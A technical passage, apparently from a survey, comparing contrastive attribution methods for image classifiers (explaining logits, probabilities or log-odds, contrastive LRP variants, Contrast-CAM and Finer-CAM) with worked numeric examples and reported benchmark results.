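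Researchers have disagreed about which of these outputs a map should explain. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) used the gradient of the class probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used the logit instead, and most later methods have done the same.

Simonyan and colleagues justified this choice for a different task, generating a typical image of a class. They started from a blank picture and adjusted the pixels to raise the class's score. Raising the probability instead could have succeeded just by lowering the scores of other classes, without making the picture look more like the target. They tried this too, and the images were less striking. They then also used logits for their saliency maps, without a separate argument.

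For a contrastive explanation, it is an advantage that a class's probability also depends on the logits of the other classes. If an elephant's trunk raises the "elephant" logit and doesn't change the "zebra" logit, it makes "zebra" less probable. A map for the "zebra" probability therefore marks the trunk as evidence against "zebra", which a map for the "zebra" logit doesn't show.

Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities over logits. Training compares the probabilities with the correct labels, so they regard the probabilities as the network's real output and the logits as an intermediate step. They also show that the gradient of the correct class's probability captures a pixel's whole effect on the training loss, whereas using logits would require the gradients for every class. They make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM, where the gradient of the probability can vanish, but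 they think integrated gradients must use probabilities, because two networks that always give the same probabilities should get the same attributions.

The log-odds address both concerns. They depend only on the probability, so networks with equal probabilities have equal log-odds, and the gradient of the log-odds has no vanishing factor.

A theorem by Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, describes what happens to Grad-CAM. Let $E_k$ be the ordinary Grad-CAM map for the logit of class *k*, before the final ReLU. The map for the probability of class *t*, also before its ReLU, is then

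$$E_t^{\text{prob}} = p_t\sum_{k\neq t}p_k\,(E_t - E_k)$$

This is a weighted sum of pairwise differences. For the zebra, it is 0.18 times "zebra minus elephant" plus 0.06 times "zebra minus lion". The proof needs only the softmax derivatives and the fact that averaging gradients is linear, so it also covers HiResCAM. In one of Cai's pictures, of a cat and a boxer dog, the ordinary Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog, but the map for the probability did not.

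Another of Cai's pictures shows the weakness of explaining the probability. ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, gave the label "axolotl" a probability within $10^{-15}$ of 1, and the map for that probability failed to highlight the animal. Rescaling should make a uniformly faint map look normal, so the cause is probably limited numerical precision. The usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds such a probability to exactly 1, which makes $1-p_t$ zero and so removes the target's entry from the starting vector.

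Cai's remedy is to explain $z_t + \log p_t$, the sum of the logit and the log-probability. This restored the axolotl, but the starting vector for the zebra becomes (1.4, −0.3, −0.1), which adds up to 1 instead of 0. Anything that every class shares therefore returns to the map at full strength, and for a confident prediction the map is the ordinary one. Computing the log-odds directly from the logits would avoid the numerical problem and keep the contrast.

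The experimental evidence is inconclusive. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tested maps on networks with a planted trigger, a pattern known to control the output. Methods in the Grad-CAM family did better when they explained probabilities, and integration-based methods did better when they explained logits, which is the reverse of what Lerma and Lucas recommend. For plain gradient methods, neither choice was consistently better. Gradient and integration methods also located the trigger better when they explained logits.

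Wang and Wang similarly conclude that maps for logits are better for locating objects, while maps for probabilities are better for showing what separates the classes. A user who wants to find every elephant in a picture may therefore prefer to explain the logit. Wang and Wang also warn that users may not know which output they are explaining. PyTorch, a widely used software library, usually supplies classifiers without the softmax layer, so popular attribution tools often explain logits even when a method's inventors intended it for probabilities.

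Explaining the probability instead of the logit subtracts the rival classes' maps and also multiplies the result by a factor that can approach zero. Much of the disagreement comes from treating these two changes as a single decision. Most arguments for using probabilities concern the subtraction, while most objections concern the factor.

### Nudging pixels in nine networks

Wang and Wang compared the contrasts by changing images according to each map. For nine convolutional networks and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, they computed four gradient maps for the correct class: the original logit gradient and the average, strongest-rival and weighted contrasts. They then raised each pixel value by a small fixed amount where the map was positive, lowered it by the same amount where the map was negative, and measured how the logit, the probability and the accuracy changed. They made these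 changes in one, two or ten steps.

The weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy the most. A larger increase in the logit did not reliably bring a larger increase in either.

In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the experiment with their own code. They found that the weighted and strongest-rival contrasts raised the probability and the accuracy, while the original gradient and the average contrast raised the logit. Their numbers differed somewhat from those in the first study, probably because the networks had newer weights.

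They also had to correct the description of the method. The update rule should be

$$x^{n+1} = \text{clamp}\Big(x^n + \tfrac{\epsilon}{N}\,\text{sign}\,\phi_t(x^n),\ \max(x^0-\epsilon,\,0),\ \min(x^0+\epsilon,\,1)\Big)$$

Here $x^0$ is the original image, *N* is the number of steps, and ε is the most that any pixel value may change. The clamp function moves a value outside the two limits back to the nearest one. Wang and Wang's printed version swaps "max" and "min", so the limits no longer keep a pixel within ε of its original value. It also computes the map from *x* instead of the current image $x^n$. If the formula were followed as printed, all ten steps would go in the same direction and amount to one large step.

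The paper gives ε as 0.001, but Wang and Wang told the Swedish team that they had used 0.003. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary digital photograph are about 0.004 apart, so even the corrected limit is less than one level and nobody could see the change.

Such small changes can shift the output because they add up over some 150,000 pixel values. To first order, a map φ changes an output *f* by

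$$\epsilon\sum_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\text{sign}(\phi_i)$$

This sum is largest when the signs in the map match those of the gradient of *f*. So for a single very small step, no map can raise the probability more than the gradient of the probability, which has the same signs as the weighted contrast. Likewise, no map can raise the logit more than the gradient of the logit. Eriksson and colleagues therefore call the results "very expected".

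The experiment is therefore weak evidence that weighted maps are better explanations, but it does show that the original and weighted gradients have opposite signs at many pixels. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the "zebra" logit by 1 and the "elephant" logit by 3. Following the original gradient means brightening the pixel, which makes "zebra" less probable, while following the weighted contrast means darkening it.

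The other two contrasts are more informative because their results do not follow from the algebra alone. The strongest-rival contrast behaved much like the weighted one, which suggests that a single rival often holds much of the remaining probability. The average contrast behaved like the original gradient.

### Why the average of 999 rivals changes so little

The Grad-CAM maps that Piland and colleagues compared follow the same pattern, since subtracting the strongest rival changed them far more than subtracting the average. They also tested a version that subtracts the logarithm of the average of $e^{z_s}$ over the rivals. The resulting score differs from the log-odds only by a constant, so this version is equivalent to the weighted contrast. Its mean squared difference from ordinary Grad-CAM was between 0.062 and 0.085 on three networks, close to the strongest-rival figures, but only 0.006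 on ConvNeXt-Tiny. This may be because ConvNeXt spreads the remaining probability over many classes, which would bring the weighted contrast closer to the average.

Wang and Wang attribute the weak effect of the average partly to dividing by a large number, 199 for their 200 bird species. Division alone can't be the reason, because the rivals' weights still add up to −1. If all the rivals had the same map as the target, subtracting their average would leave nothing.

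The more important reason, which they also give, is that the rivals' maps cancel each other. Each class's gradient can be split into a part that all classes share and a part of its own. A pixel that counts for some rivals counts against others, so their own parts largely disappear from the average. If those parts were independent and equally large, the average of 999 of them would be about 3% as large as a single one. The shared part remains, but it is small in ordinary ImageNet networks.

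The average contrast therefore removes what "zebra" has in common with teapots and fire engines, but very little of what it has in common with elephants. This is because the map for "elephant" has a weight of 1/999, however high that class scored.

Piland and colleagues see the similarity to Grad-CAM as an advantage, because they wanted a replacement that resists manipulation but otherwise gives familiar maps. They add that the average of many logits fluctuates less than the largest one, which should make the maps less noisy. But a user whose maps for two classes look the same needs a map that differs from ordinary Grad-CAM. The average is stable because it describes no particular rival. If the logits of 999 rivals followed a normal distribution, the largest would typically lie more than three standard deviations above the average.

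The weighted contrast can have the same problem. Eriksson and colleagues saw no difference between the weighted and ordinary maps for the predicted class when the network gave that class a very high probability. In such cases the second most likely class often had a probability below 0.001, much closer to that of the third class than to that of the first. When no alternative stands out, the weights spread over many classes whose maps cancel, much as they do in the average.

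They also suggest that subtracting the other classes' maps from a dominant class's map changes little because the other maps are much weaker. For 1,000 random ImageNet images and 145 target classes, the gradient tended to be larger when the logit was larger, and they estimate that a dominant class's map is three to four times as strong as the others. They propose scaling the maps to equal strength before subtracting, but the result would then no longer be the gradient of the probability or the log-odds.

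A user may most want a contrast when the network is confident, for instance when it is confident in the wrong label. Suppose a network gives "zebra" 0.98 and "elephant" 0.002 for a photograph of an elephant. The weighted contrast for "zebra" gives "elephant" only a tenth of the rivals' weight. The user can find out why the network chose "zebra" over the correct answer only by naming "elephant" as the foil, or by making "elephant" the target, which gives "zebra" 98% of the weight.

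## How does relevance propagation become contrastive?

LRP is linear in its starting vector, just as gradients are. Doubling the relevance at the top doubles the relevance of every pixel, and the map for the sum of two starting vectors is the sum of their maps. But the z+ rule, which shares each unit's relevance only among positive contributions, is not linear in the network's weights, so the same starting vector can produce a very different contrast with LRP than with gradients.

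In this example, the last layer has three classes and three features. The table shows how much each feature contributes to each logit (its activation multiplied by the weight).

| | Stripes | Trunk | Grass | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 6 | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| Elephant | −2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Lion | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Ordinary LRP starts with a relevance of 6 at "zebra". The positive contributions are 6 from the stripes and 2 from the grass, so the stripes receive 4.5 and the grass 1.5. The trunk receives nothing, although it lowers the "zebra" logit by 2. The contrastive versions of LRP bring back some of this negative evidence in different ways.

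### A class against its own opposite

In excitation backprop, Zhang and colleagues treat the z+ rule as a random walk. The walk starts at the target class's output and moves down one layer at a time, reaching each unit in the next layer with a probability proportional to that unit's positive contribution. A unit's value on the map is the probability that the walk passes through it, so the values in each layer add up to 1.

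To make it contrastive, they invent an opposite for each class by reversing the signs of its last-layer weights. The opposite of "elephant" is "non-elephant". They then subtract the opposite's map from the class's own:

$$C - \bar{C} = P_0\,(P_1 - \bar{P}_1)\,P_2 \cdots P_{n-1}$$

Here $P_0$ is the starting vector, $P_1$ holds the step probabilities for the last layer, and $\bar{P}_1$ holds those for the reversed weights. The lower layers are the same for both maps, so the method can subtract at the top and carry the result down in a single pass. Finally, it sets negative values to zero.

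In the example, the walk from "zebra" goes to the stripes with probability 0.75 and to the grass with probability 0.25. The walk from "non-zebra" always goes to the trunk, the only feature that counts against "zebra". Subtracting the second walk's probabilities from the first's gives 0.75 for the stripes, −1 for the trunk and 0.25 for the grass.

This comparison explains why the network chose "zebra" rather than "not zebra", so a user cannot name another class, such as "elephant", as the foil. That suited the networks in these experiments, because Zhang and colleagues had retrained the last layer for photographs with several labels, where the network can accept or reject each class separately.

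The contrast greatly improved accuracy in the pointing game. The table shows the results for the difficult subset, in percent. CNN-S is an improved version of AlexNet.

| Network | VOC, ordinary | VOC, contrastive | COCO, ordinary | COCO, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-S | 52.9 | 61.7 | 27.7 | 37.0 |
| VGG16 | 55.1 | 66.8 | 32.5 | 44.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 60.4 | 72.3 | 37.1 | 48.3 |

Zhang and colleagues also applied the idea to other methods, using GoogLeNet and the difficult VOC images. DeconvNet, which sets negative signals to zero during its backward pass, improved from 49.4% to 67.7%. Class activation mapping (CAM), a forerunner of Grad-CAM that keeps negative weights, stayed at 61.9%. Its map for the opposite class is the original with the signs reversed, so subtracting it doubles every value without moving the highest point. Maps of gradient size are identical for a class and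 its opposite, so their difference is zero everywhere. The contrast therefore helped the methods that had discarded negative evidence, probably because it restores some of that evidence at the last layer.

Normalisation also mattered. Without the division that makes each unit's step probabilities add up to 1, the contrastive version scored 41.6%, slightly worse than always pointing at the centre of the image. Normalising only the two finished maps before subtracting them gave 58.1%, still below the 60.4% for ordinary excitation backprop.

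The contrast made the method worse at outlining a large object. When Zhang and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around the main objects in ImageNet photographs, the error rate was 57.0% with the contrast and 38.7% without it. They explain that a contrastive map usually marks only the most distinctive part of an object.

A test of matching phrases to image regions showed the same trade-off. Adding the contrast raised the share of correct first guesses from 15.0% to 21.2% for small regions, but lowered it from 28.5% to 26.2% over all regions.

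### Two versions of contrastive LRP

Gu and colleagues brought this idea to LRP and carried the relevance all the way down to the pixels. Their method, contrastive LRP or CLRP, works in three steps:

1. Run LRP from the target class, starting with its logit $z_t$, to get a map $R$.
2. Run LRP from an opposite of the target, starting with the same total relevance, to get a map $R_{\text{dual}}$.
3. Subtract the maps and keep only the positive part, $\max(0,\ R - R_{\text{dual}})$.

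LRP preserves the total relevance, so both maps add up to $z_t$ and need no rescaling before the subtraction. Gu and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because rescaling a map by its maximum can let one noisy pixel determine the strength of the whole map.

The two versions of CLRP differ in how they construct the opposite. CLRP1 divides the target's logit evenly among all the other classes. As Iwana and colleagues point out, this is the same as a single pass from a starting vector with $z_t$ for the target and $-z_t/(N-1)$ for each other class, where *N* is the number of classes. CLRP2 negates the target's last-layer weights, as Zhang and colleagues did.

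In the example, CLRP1 gives "elephant" and "lion" a relevance of 3 each. Of the elephant's 3, 2 go to the trunk and 1 to the grass. All of the lion's 3 go to the grass. CLRP2 gives all 6 to the trunk. The next table shows the results before the methods remove negative values. It also includes a later method, softmax-gradient LRP, rescaled so that "zebra" also starts with 6.

| | Stripes | Trunk | Grass |
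|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LRP | 4.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| CLRP1 | 4.5 | −2 | −2.5 |
| CLRP2 | 4.5 | −6 | 1.5 |
| Softmax-gradient LRP | 4.5 | −3.5 | −1.0 |

The grass adds 2 to every logit, so it doesn't favour any class. CLRP1 counts it against "zebra" because grass makes up a larger share of the positive evidence for the other two classes, whereas CLRP2 counts it in favour of "zebra" because it doesn't take the other classes into account.

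The two versions had similar accuracy in the pointing game on VGG16, and Gu and colleagues took this as a sign that the versions are equivalent. But the example shows that they can give the same feature opposite signs, so similar accuracy doesn't mean they explain the same thing.

In photographs of zebras and elephants, both versions marked only the target animal, even when there was a herd of each. Gu and colleagues found that the maps for different classes always differed in such photographs, but did not always make sense to a person. Maps for closely related classes remained similar.

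They also ran a masking test on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the correct label as the target. The table shows the average drop in that class's output after they covered the highest point on each map.

| | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Plain gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| CLRP1 | 0.209 | 0.384 |
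| CLRP2 | 0.203 | 0.391 |

On AlexNet, CLRP1 produced a 29% larger drop than ordinary LRP. On VGG16, the drop was only about 4% larger for CLRP1 and 5% larger for CLRP2, and guided backpropagation did much better than either. Guided backpropagation's maps hardly change with the target class, so a method can evidently do well in this test without being class-sensitive.

The pointing game gave similar results. Gu and colleagues kept the brightest part of each map, up to a chosen share of its total value, and checked whether it lay inside the box around the labelled object. Both versions of CLRP were clearly more accurate than LRP at every share they tried. On VGG16, guided backpropagation was more accurate than both when they kept only the brightest points.

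### Subtracting the likely rivals most

Iwana and colleagues objected to treating all the other classes equally. In a small example, they showed that penalties from two other classes can cancel the relevance of a hidden unit that strongly supports the target. CLRP1 then assigns relevance to the wrong input.

Softmax-gradient LRP uses the gradient of the target's probability as the starting vector, so the likeliest rivals get the largest shares of the subtracted relevance. For the zebra, "elephant" gets 88% and "lion" gets 12%. The method then applies the same rules as CLRP and removes the negative values.

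In a photograph labelled "spider web", the contrastive method removed almost all of the spider from the map. For "submarine", it removed a person and some buildings, and for "banjo", the guitars and a chair. It also seemed to help when the target had many similar classes, as with the water ouzel, one of about 60 kinds of bird in ImageNet.

When the target was the correct label, masking the patch rated highest by softmax-gradient LRP lowered the class's output more than masking the patch rated highest by LRP or CLRP, at every patch size from 1 to 9 pixels. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, did slightly better than softmax-gradient LRP with patches of 5 pixels or more.

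Softmax-gradient LRP was also the most accurate LRP method in their version of the pointing game. Guided Grad-CAM was more accurate when they kept less than 67% of the positive pixels, and less accurate when they kept more.

Softmax-gradient LRP worked poorly when the target filled the whole image or was only a minor part of the scene, such as some chocolate sauce. Iwana and colleagues think the other classes overwhelmed the target, and they found the same weakness in CLRP. When an object fills the image, the same pixels provide evidence for both the target and competing labels, so subtracting the competing evidence is likely to remove much of the object too.

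### Why an even spread removes so much

With gradients, subtracting the average map of all the other classes changes little, because those maps mostly cancel out. CLRP1 subtracts the same kind of average, but the subtraction removes a lot.

The difference comes from the z+ rule, whose maps contain no negative values when they start from positive relevance, so averaging them cannot cancel anything. Each map adds up to the relevance it started with, and so does their average. If all the classes have nearly the same map, the average is nearly the same as the target's map, and subtracting it removes almost everything.

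In the earlier network with two units per layer, the difference between the two classes' maps after five layers is only (0.010, −0.010), although the starting vector was (1, −1).

In a fully converged network, nothing would remain. The z+ rule passes on all the relevance it receives, so every column of the combined backward matrix adds up to 1. Once all the columns point in the same direction, they must be identical. Calling this shared column *c*, the map for any starting vector *v* is

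$$\Big(\sum_k v_k\Big)\,c$$

The entries of a contrastive starting vector sum to zero, so the map is zero everywhere. The contrast removes exactly the part of the map that is the same for every class and leaves only the part that has not yet converged.

### What the remainder can show

Sixt and colleagues therefore argue that subtraction makes the maps more sensitive to the class without solving the underlying problem. They compare the results of contrastive LRP to the faint difference between their maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Their formula for contrastive LRP differs slightly from Gu's because it starts the second map from the other classes' logits instead of an even spread. This makes little difference to the objection, since converged maps look the same whatever the starting vector.

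A small remainder can still be a good explanation. In the network with two units, (0.010, −0.010) has the same pattern as the starting vector but is a hundred times weaker. If software brightens the map for display, the user gets the right answer.

Larger networks can distort the pattern as well as weaken it. Take a layer with three units in a row, where each unit passes most of its relevance straight down and some to the others:

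$$M=\frac{1}{15}\begin{pmatrix}10 & 4 & 1\\ 4 & 7 & 4\\ 1 & 4 & 10\end{pmatrix}$$

Class A starts on the left unit, B on the middle one and C on the right. The table shows two contrasts after five such layers.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rather than B, at the start | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| A rather than B, after five layers | 0.0390 | −0.0003 | −0.0387 |
| A rather than C, at the start | 1 | 0 | −1 |
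| A rather than C, after five layers | 0.0778 | 0 | −0.0778 |

After rescaling, the two contrasts are almost the same. The map for "A rather than B" puts nearly all the evidence for B on the right, where C started. Subtraction has removed the pattern shared by all three classes, but the next most persistent pattern dominates both contrasts. The layers determine this pattern, and the starting vector mainly affects its strength and sign. The early layers of a real network can shape what is left after subtraction in the same way.

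The localisation results show that some useful information survives. Sixt and colleagues warn that contrastive excitation backprop would lose its class sensitivity again in networks with more dense layers. Although VGG16 has two dense layers below the one where the subtraction happens, the contrast still raised its accuracy on the difficult VOC images by 11.7 percentage points. GoogLeNet, with only one dense layer, improved by 11.9 points. But both passes stopped at a pooling layer above the pixels, so these results don't show what would have survived the remaining layers.

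Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, offer an explanation for such gains. They arranged four photographs from different classes in a grid and measured how much of a map's positive relevance fell on the target's photograph. LRP did very well, even at the pixel level, when it used the z+ rule in the convolutional layers and, in the dense layers, a rule that keeps negative contributions. A version that gave positive contributions little or no extra weight in the convolutional layers did poorly at the pixel level.

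They attribute this to the signs of the relevance values. A rule that ignores negative contributions cannot turn positive relevance into negative relevance as it passes down the network. If the upper layers assign positive relevance to the zebra and negative relevance to the elephant, the pixels below will tend to have the same signs. Rao and colleagues did not test CLRP, but its subtraction also sets the signs at the top, so the same explanation probably applies.

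This explanation is compatible with Sixt and colleagues' objection, since in their tests of mixed rules on VGG16, whole regions changed with the class but the details within them did not. A contrastive LRP map can likewise correctly show which animal matters, but its sharp edges and textures are much weaker evidence of what distinguishes the two classes.

Gu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the remainder carries information. They used both ordinary LRP and CLRP2 to explain eight hidden units in the first dense layer of VGG16, for a photograph of a toyshop. LRP gave nearly the same map for all eight. With CLRP2, one map centred on a toy lion, another on a gorilla, and others on a monkey, a panda or a tiger.

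Gu and colleagues covered the highest point on each map and measured the effect on all eight units. The unit whose map they used usually lost the most activation. This is better evidence than a large drop for the labelled class, because a map that only marked conspicuous objects would not single out the right unit. The published results cover only one photograph, though they report similar results for other units and patch sizes. The pass also began two layers below the class outputs, so it had fewer layers in which to converge.

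### Shared contributions no longer cancel

If the entries of the starting vector sum to zero, anything added equally to every logit is guaranteed to cancel with gradients, but not with the z+ rule, as the grass example showed. In the next example, the original network has a logit of 4 for class A and 1.5 for class B. The altered network has a third feature that adds 4 to both logits, so the probabilities stay the same. Both networks use the starting vector (1, −1).

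| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions to A, original | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Contributions to B, original | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| z+ contrast, original | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Contributions to A, altered | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Contributions to B, altered | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| z+ contrast, altered | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.23 |

Feature 1 adds 1 more to A than to B in both networks, but the z+ contrast counts it against A in the original network and for A in the altered one. This is because the rule uses each feature's share of the positive evidence for a class. In the original network, feature 1 provides half of the positive evidence for A but two thirds of that for B. The third feature changes both totals and therefore every share.

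Softmax-gradient LRP has this problem too. Its starting vector depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for both networks, but the shares passed down from it differ. CLRP2 can fail completely. Adding a large enough amount to the last-layer weights of every class makes all of the target's weights positive. The target's opposite then has no positive contributions to pass down, so CLRP2 gives the ordinary LRP map.

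Rao and colleagues describe a more general form of this weakness. Two networks that always give the same outputs can have different relevance maps under the z+ rule, and one can construct a network in which pixels that don't affect the output receive high relevance.

One way to restore the cancellation is to subtract the two classes' weights before distributing any relevance. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) does this for language models, which give a logit to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It subtracts the output weights of one token from those of another, which cancels any constant added to every logit, and then measures how much each part of the model contributes along the resulting direction.

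But combining this step with the z+ rule would bring back the original problem, because the combined output would pass down only positive relevance. After enough layers, its map would look like every other map.

### Recent work on LRP

Recent papers disagree about how well the problem has been solved. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, presents contrastive LRP and softmax-gradient LRP as methods that make explanations class-discriminative. *EVO-LRP* (2025), however, notes that standard LRP may ignore the class unless its design prevents this, and describes contrasting the maps of different classes as a workaround.

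The display scale can also hide the difference between two LRP maps. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) shows LRP maps for a satellite image that contains urban and agricultural land. The values for urban land reach 1 on the normalised scale, while those for agricultural land reach only 0.02. A user could not see this difference if software brightened each map separately.

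Some of the newest contrastive work applies LRP to language models. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) investigates why a model produced an incorrect token rather than a plausible alternative. It traces the difference between the two tokens' logits back to the input tokens and the model's internal layers. It does this with AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. AttnLRP does not strictly preserve the total relevance from layer to layer, but the paper uses it because it reflected the model's behaviour more faithfully than the alternatives.

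The choice of rules still matters a lot. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) compared LRP and AttnLRP on sentences where the relevant word was known, using a pointing game based on the two highest-rated tokens. On Llama-3.2-3B, AttnLRP scored 88.5% and LRP 74.7%. On GPT2-XL, an older model, LRP scored higher, at 82.3% to AttnLRP's 77.9%.

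## How does Grad-CAM become contrastive?

Grad-CAM avoids the main problem of contrastive LRP because it uses ordinary gradients and stops at a late layer. It is also linear up to its final ReLU, so before that step the map for a difference of two logits equals the difference of their maps. Making Grad-CAM contrastive takes little more than a new starting vector for the backward pass. Researchers have proposed several such vectors, and the resulting maps mean different things.

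### Reversing the gradient

In the original Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues took a step toward contrastive maps by reversing the sign of the gradient before averaging it and leaving the other steps unchanged. They called the results counterfactual explanations. For "zebra", such a map marks the places that lower the "zebra" logit, and removing what is there should make the network more confident in that class.

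The starting vector has −1 for the target and 0 for every other class, so before the ReLU the resulting map is the ordinary map with its signs reversed. After the ReLU, it shows the values that the ordinary map's ReLU removed. A single map with a different colour for each sign would show both sets of values.

AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022), in *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, interpret such a map as answering the question "what if the object were not there?" In their example, a photograph of a cat and a bull-mastiff dog, the reversed map for "bull-mastiff" highlights the cat. They conclude that the network would have based its decision on the cat if the dog had been absent. But the map depends only on the "bull-mastiff" logit, so it can show that the cat counts against "bull-mastiff" but not which class the cat supports. Contributions that every class shares also stay in the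 map, since nothing cancels them.

*Explainable Image Recognition via Enhanced Slot-attention Based Classifier* (2024) objects that a reversed map may fail to highlight the regions that support a negative explanation. This can happen when evidence for and against a class falls in the same cell. If one feature in a cell contributes −3 to "zebra" and another contributes 4, the total is 1, and the reversed map leaves the cell blank.

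### Contrast-CAM

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) presents Contrast-CAM, a method that lets the user name a foil *Q*. It uses the cross-entropy loss, which in training measures how little probability the network gives to the correct label. Contrast-CAM computes this loss as if *Q* were the correct label and backpropagates it to the last convolutional layer. The remaining steps are the same as in Grad-CAM.

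The loss is $-\log p_Q$, so the starting vector is the list of class probabilities with 1 subtracted from the foil's entry. This is the starting vector for the foil's log-probability with the signs reversed. Evidence for a class with a positive entry would raise the loss, so the map shows evidence against the foil. The table gives three cases.

| Probabilities (zebra, elephant, lion) | Foil | Zebra | Elephant | Lion |
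|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | elephant | 0.60 | −0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.98, 0.015, 0.005 | elephant | 0.98 | −0.985 | 0.005 |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | zebra | −0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

In the first row, "lion" has a positive weight although the user asked only about zebras and elephants. Evidence for a lion makes "elephant" less probable, so it counts as a reason not to choose "elephant". The map therefore shows why the network didn't choose "elephant", rather than why it chose "zebra" over "elephant". Apart from its strength, it is the log-odds map for "elephant" with the signs reversed.

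This may explain a result that AlRegib and Prabhushankar describe. They asked why the network chose "bull-mastiff" rather than "boxer", another breed, for the photograph of the dog and the cat. Contrast-CAM highlighted the dog's heavy jowls, which is a sensible answer. It also highlighted the cat, although a cat is an equally good reason not to choose either breed.

When the network is almost certain of its prediction, as in the second row, the other classes have hardly any weight and the starting vector is nearly (1, −1, 0). Contrast-CAM then explains the logit difference.

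The third row uses the predicted class as its own foil. The resulting map marks whatever keeps the network from being fully confident, even though "Why zebra rather than zebra?" is not a sensible question. In the photograph of the dog and the cat, it highlighted the cat. Selvaraju and colleagues' reversed map has a similar purpose, but Contrast-CAM also uses the logits of the rival classes, and its weights sum to zero, so shared contributions cancel.

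### Why most foils give the same map

Prabhushankar and colleagues' main example is a photograph of a spoonbill, a pink wading bird that resembles a flamingo. The ordinary Grad-CAM map for "spoonbill" highlights the body, which has the same shape and colour in both birds. With "flamingo" as the foil, the map highlights the neck. Prabhushankar and colleagues explain that a flamingo has a longer, S-shaped neck. This explanation is plausible, but the map only marks a location, so the viewer has to infer the reason.

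When AlRegib and Prabhushankar changed the foil to "fox", the map covered all the visible parts of the bird. Most of the 999 possible foils for an ImageNet prediction give the same map, as Prabhushankar and colleagues point out. For a prediction of "bull-mastiff", the map highlights the dog's face whether the foil is "golf ball" or "minibus". When Prabhushankar and colleagues computed all 999 maps for one photograph, they had to multiply the variance between the maps by five to make it easy to see.

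An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the dog's face as a whole contributes 8 to "bull-mastiff", 7 to "boxer" and 0 to "golf ball", while the snout contributes 5, 1 and 0 to the same classes.

| Map | Face | Snout |
|---|---|---|
| Bull-mastiff | 8 | 5 |
| Bull-mastiff rather than golf ball | 8 | 5 |
| Bull-mastiff rather than boxer | 1 | 4 |

The contrast changes the map only if the foil depends on some of the same features as the target. In one experiment, the map for "bull-mastiff rather than boxer" picked out the snout. An unrelated foil will usually give something close to the ordinary map. For example, the features that are active in a picture of a dog mostly have little to do with golf balls, so using "golf ball" as the foil leaves almost nothing to subtract.

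*VOICE* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2024) uses the differences between foils' maps to measure how uncertain an explanation is. It compares the maps for all foils above a chosen probability and marks the pixels whose values vary most from foil to foil.

The published examples of Contrast-CAM are mostly single pictures. One map, explaining why the network chose a convertible rather than a coupé, highlights the car's roof. Another follows a geological fault when the foil is a salt dome. Both maps make sense, but a few examples can't show how often the method works.

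One application is doubtful for a mathematical reason. Prabhushankar and colleagues also used a network that rates image quality with a single number. It gave a distorted photograph of a lighthouse a score of 0.58, and they asked why not 0.75, and why not 1. The first map marked distortions in the lighthouse, and the second also marked the cliff and parts of the sky. They used the squared difference between the score *P* and the foil *Q* as the loss, and its gradient is

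$$\frac{\partial (P-Q)^2}{\partial A} = 2(P-Q)\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial A}$$

Changing *Q* changes only the factor in front, from −0.34 to −0.84. The network rates the image in patches, so this factor may differ between patches. Within a patch, however, the two questions must give the same pattern at different strengths. The displayed maps kept their original scale, so the extra regions in the second map may have been too faint to see in the first. A network with a single output has no second set of weights to subtract.

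### Finer-CAM

Finer-CAM is a contrastive method for classes that look alike, such as related species of birds. Its developers, Zhang and colleagues, are not the group behind excitation backprop. They subtract the foil's logit only in part, using a strength γ that the user can adjust:

$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial (z_c - \gamma z_d)}{\partial A_{ij}^k} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma\,\alpha_k^d$$

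Here *c* is the target and *d* is the foil. By default, γ is 0.6 and the method averages the result over three similar classes, so the starting vector has 1 for the target and −0.2 for each of the three. The user doesn't need a picture of the other species, because the network's weights for that class are enough.

With one foil, the score can also be written as

$$z_c - 0.6\,z_d = 0.4\,z_c + 0.6\,(z_c - z_d)$$

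So before the ReLU, the default map is 40% ordinary Grad-CAM and 60% contrast. Contributions that every class shares keep 40% of their strength, and the map has only part of the protection against misleading networks that a full logit difference provides.

The earlier example of the blue grosbeak and the grandala, which have very similar last-layer weights, illustrates the effect of γ. The body counted 20 towards each species, while the wing counted 7 towards "grosbeak" and 3 towards "grandala". The table shows Finer-CAM's map for "grosbeak" with "grandala" as the only foil.

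| γ | Body | Wing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary Grad-CAM) | 20 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 5.2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 4.6 |
| 1 (full contrast) | 0 | 4 |

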